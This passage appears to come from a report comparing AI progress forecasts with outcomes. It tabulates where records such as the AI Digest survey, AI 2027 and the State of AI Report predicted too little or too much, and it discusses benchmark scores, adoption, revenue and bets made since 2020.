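The table lists the errors by direction. In the State of AI row, the misses named are only the ones its writers discuss.

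| Record | Questions with an answer | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 38 | All four AI tests | Hydrogen and carbon capture |
| Expert panel, 2025–26 | 2 early comparisons | Coding score, probably task length | None yet |
| Metaculus review | 152 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 10 | Security and computer-use scores, revenue, weapons rating | Software repairs, public concern |
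| *AI 2027*, first year | 15 numerical predictions | OpenAI's revenue | Software repairs, valuation, help with research |
| State of AI Report | 69 | Humanoid investment | Chip controls, billion-dollar training run, company deals |
| Taylor's list for 2025 | 12 | One word puzzle | Nine others |

On test scores, the larger forecasting records match the bets. People who expected slow or moderate progress made forecasts that were too low, often by a wide margin. They included experts and superforecasters as well as the few skeptics who bet. The optimists' wins since 2020 are therefore unlikely to be just luck or selective reporting. But the optimists who forecast test scores for 2025 were about right on average, and they overestimated progress on software repairs.

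The records only partly support the idea that optimists expect AI to spread too quickly. Optimists were too early on driverless cars, everyday assistants and how much AI would speed up research. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as skeptics do. However, optimists underestimated revenue in the survey and slightly in *AI 2027*, and Robin Hanson's side lost on it in 2024. Customers can start paying for a chatbot within minutes, without waiting for a regulator or a factory, and they may pay for it well before it makes them much more productive.

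Optimists have won every decided bet made since 2020, while most of the dated promises about 2025 failed. The winning bettors had allowed three to five years for a narrow test, such as five pictures or a set of exam scores. Most of the failed promises allowed about a year or less, and several were about something close to general intelligence.
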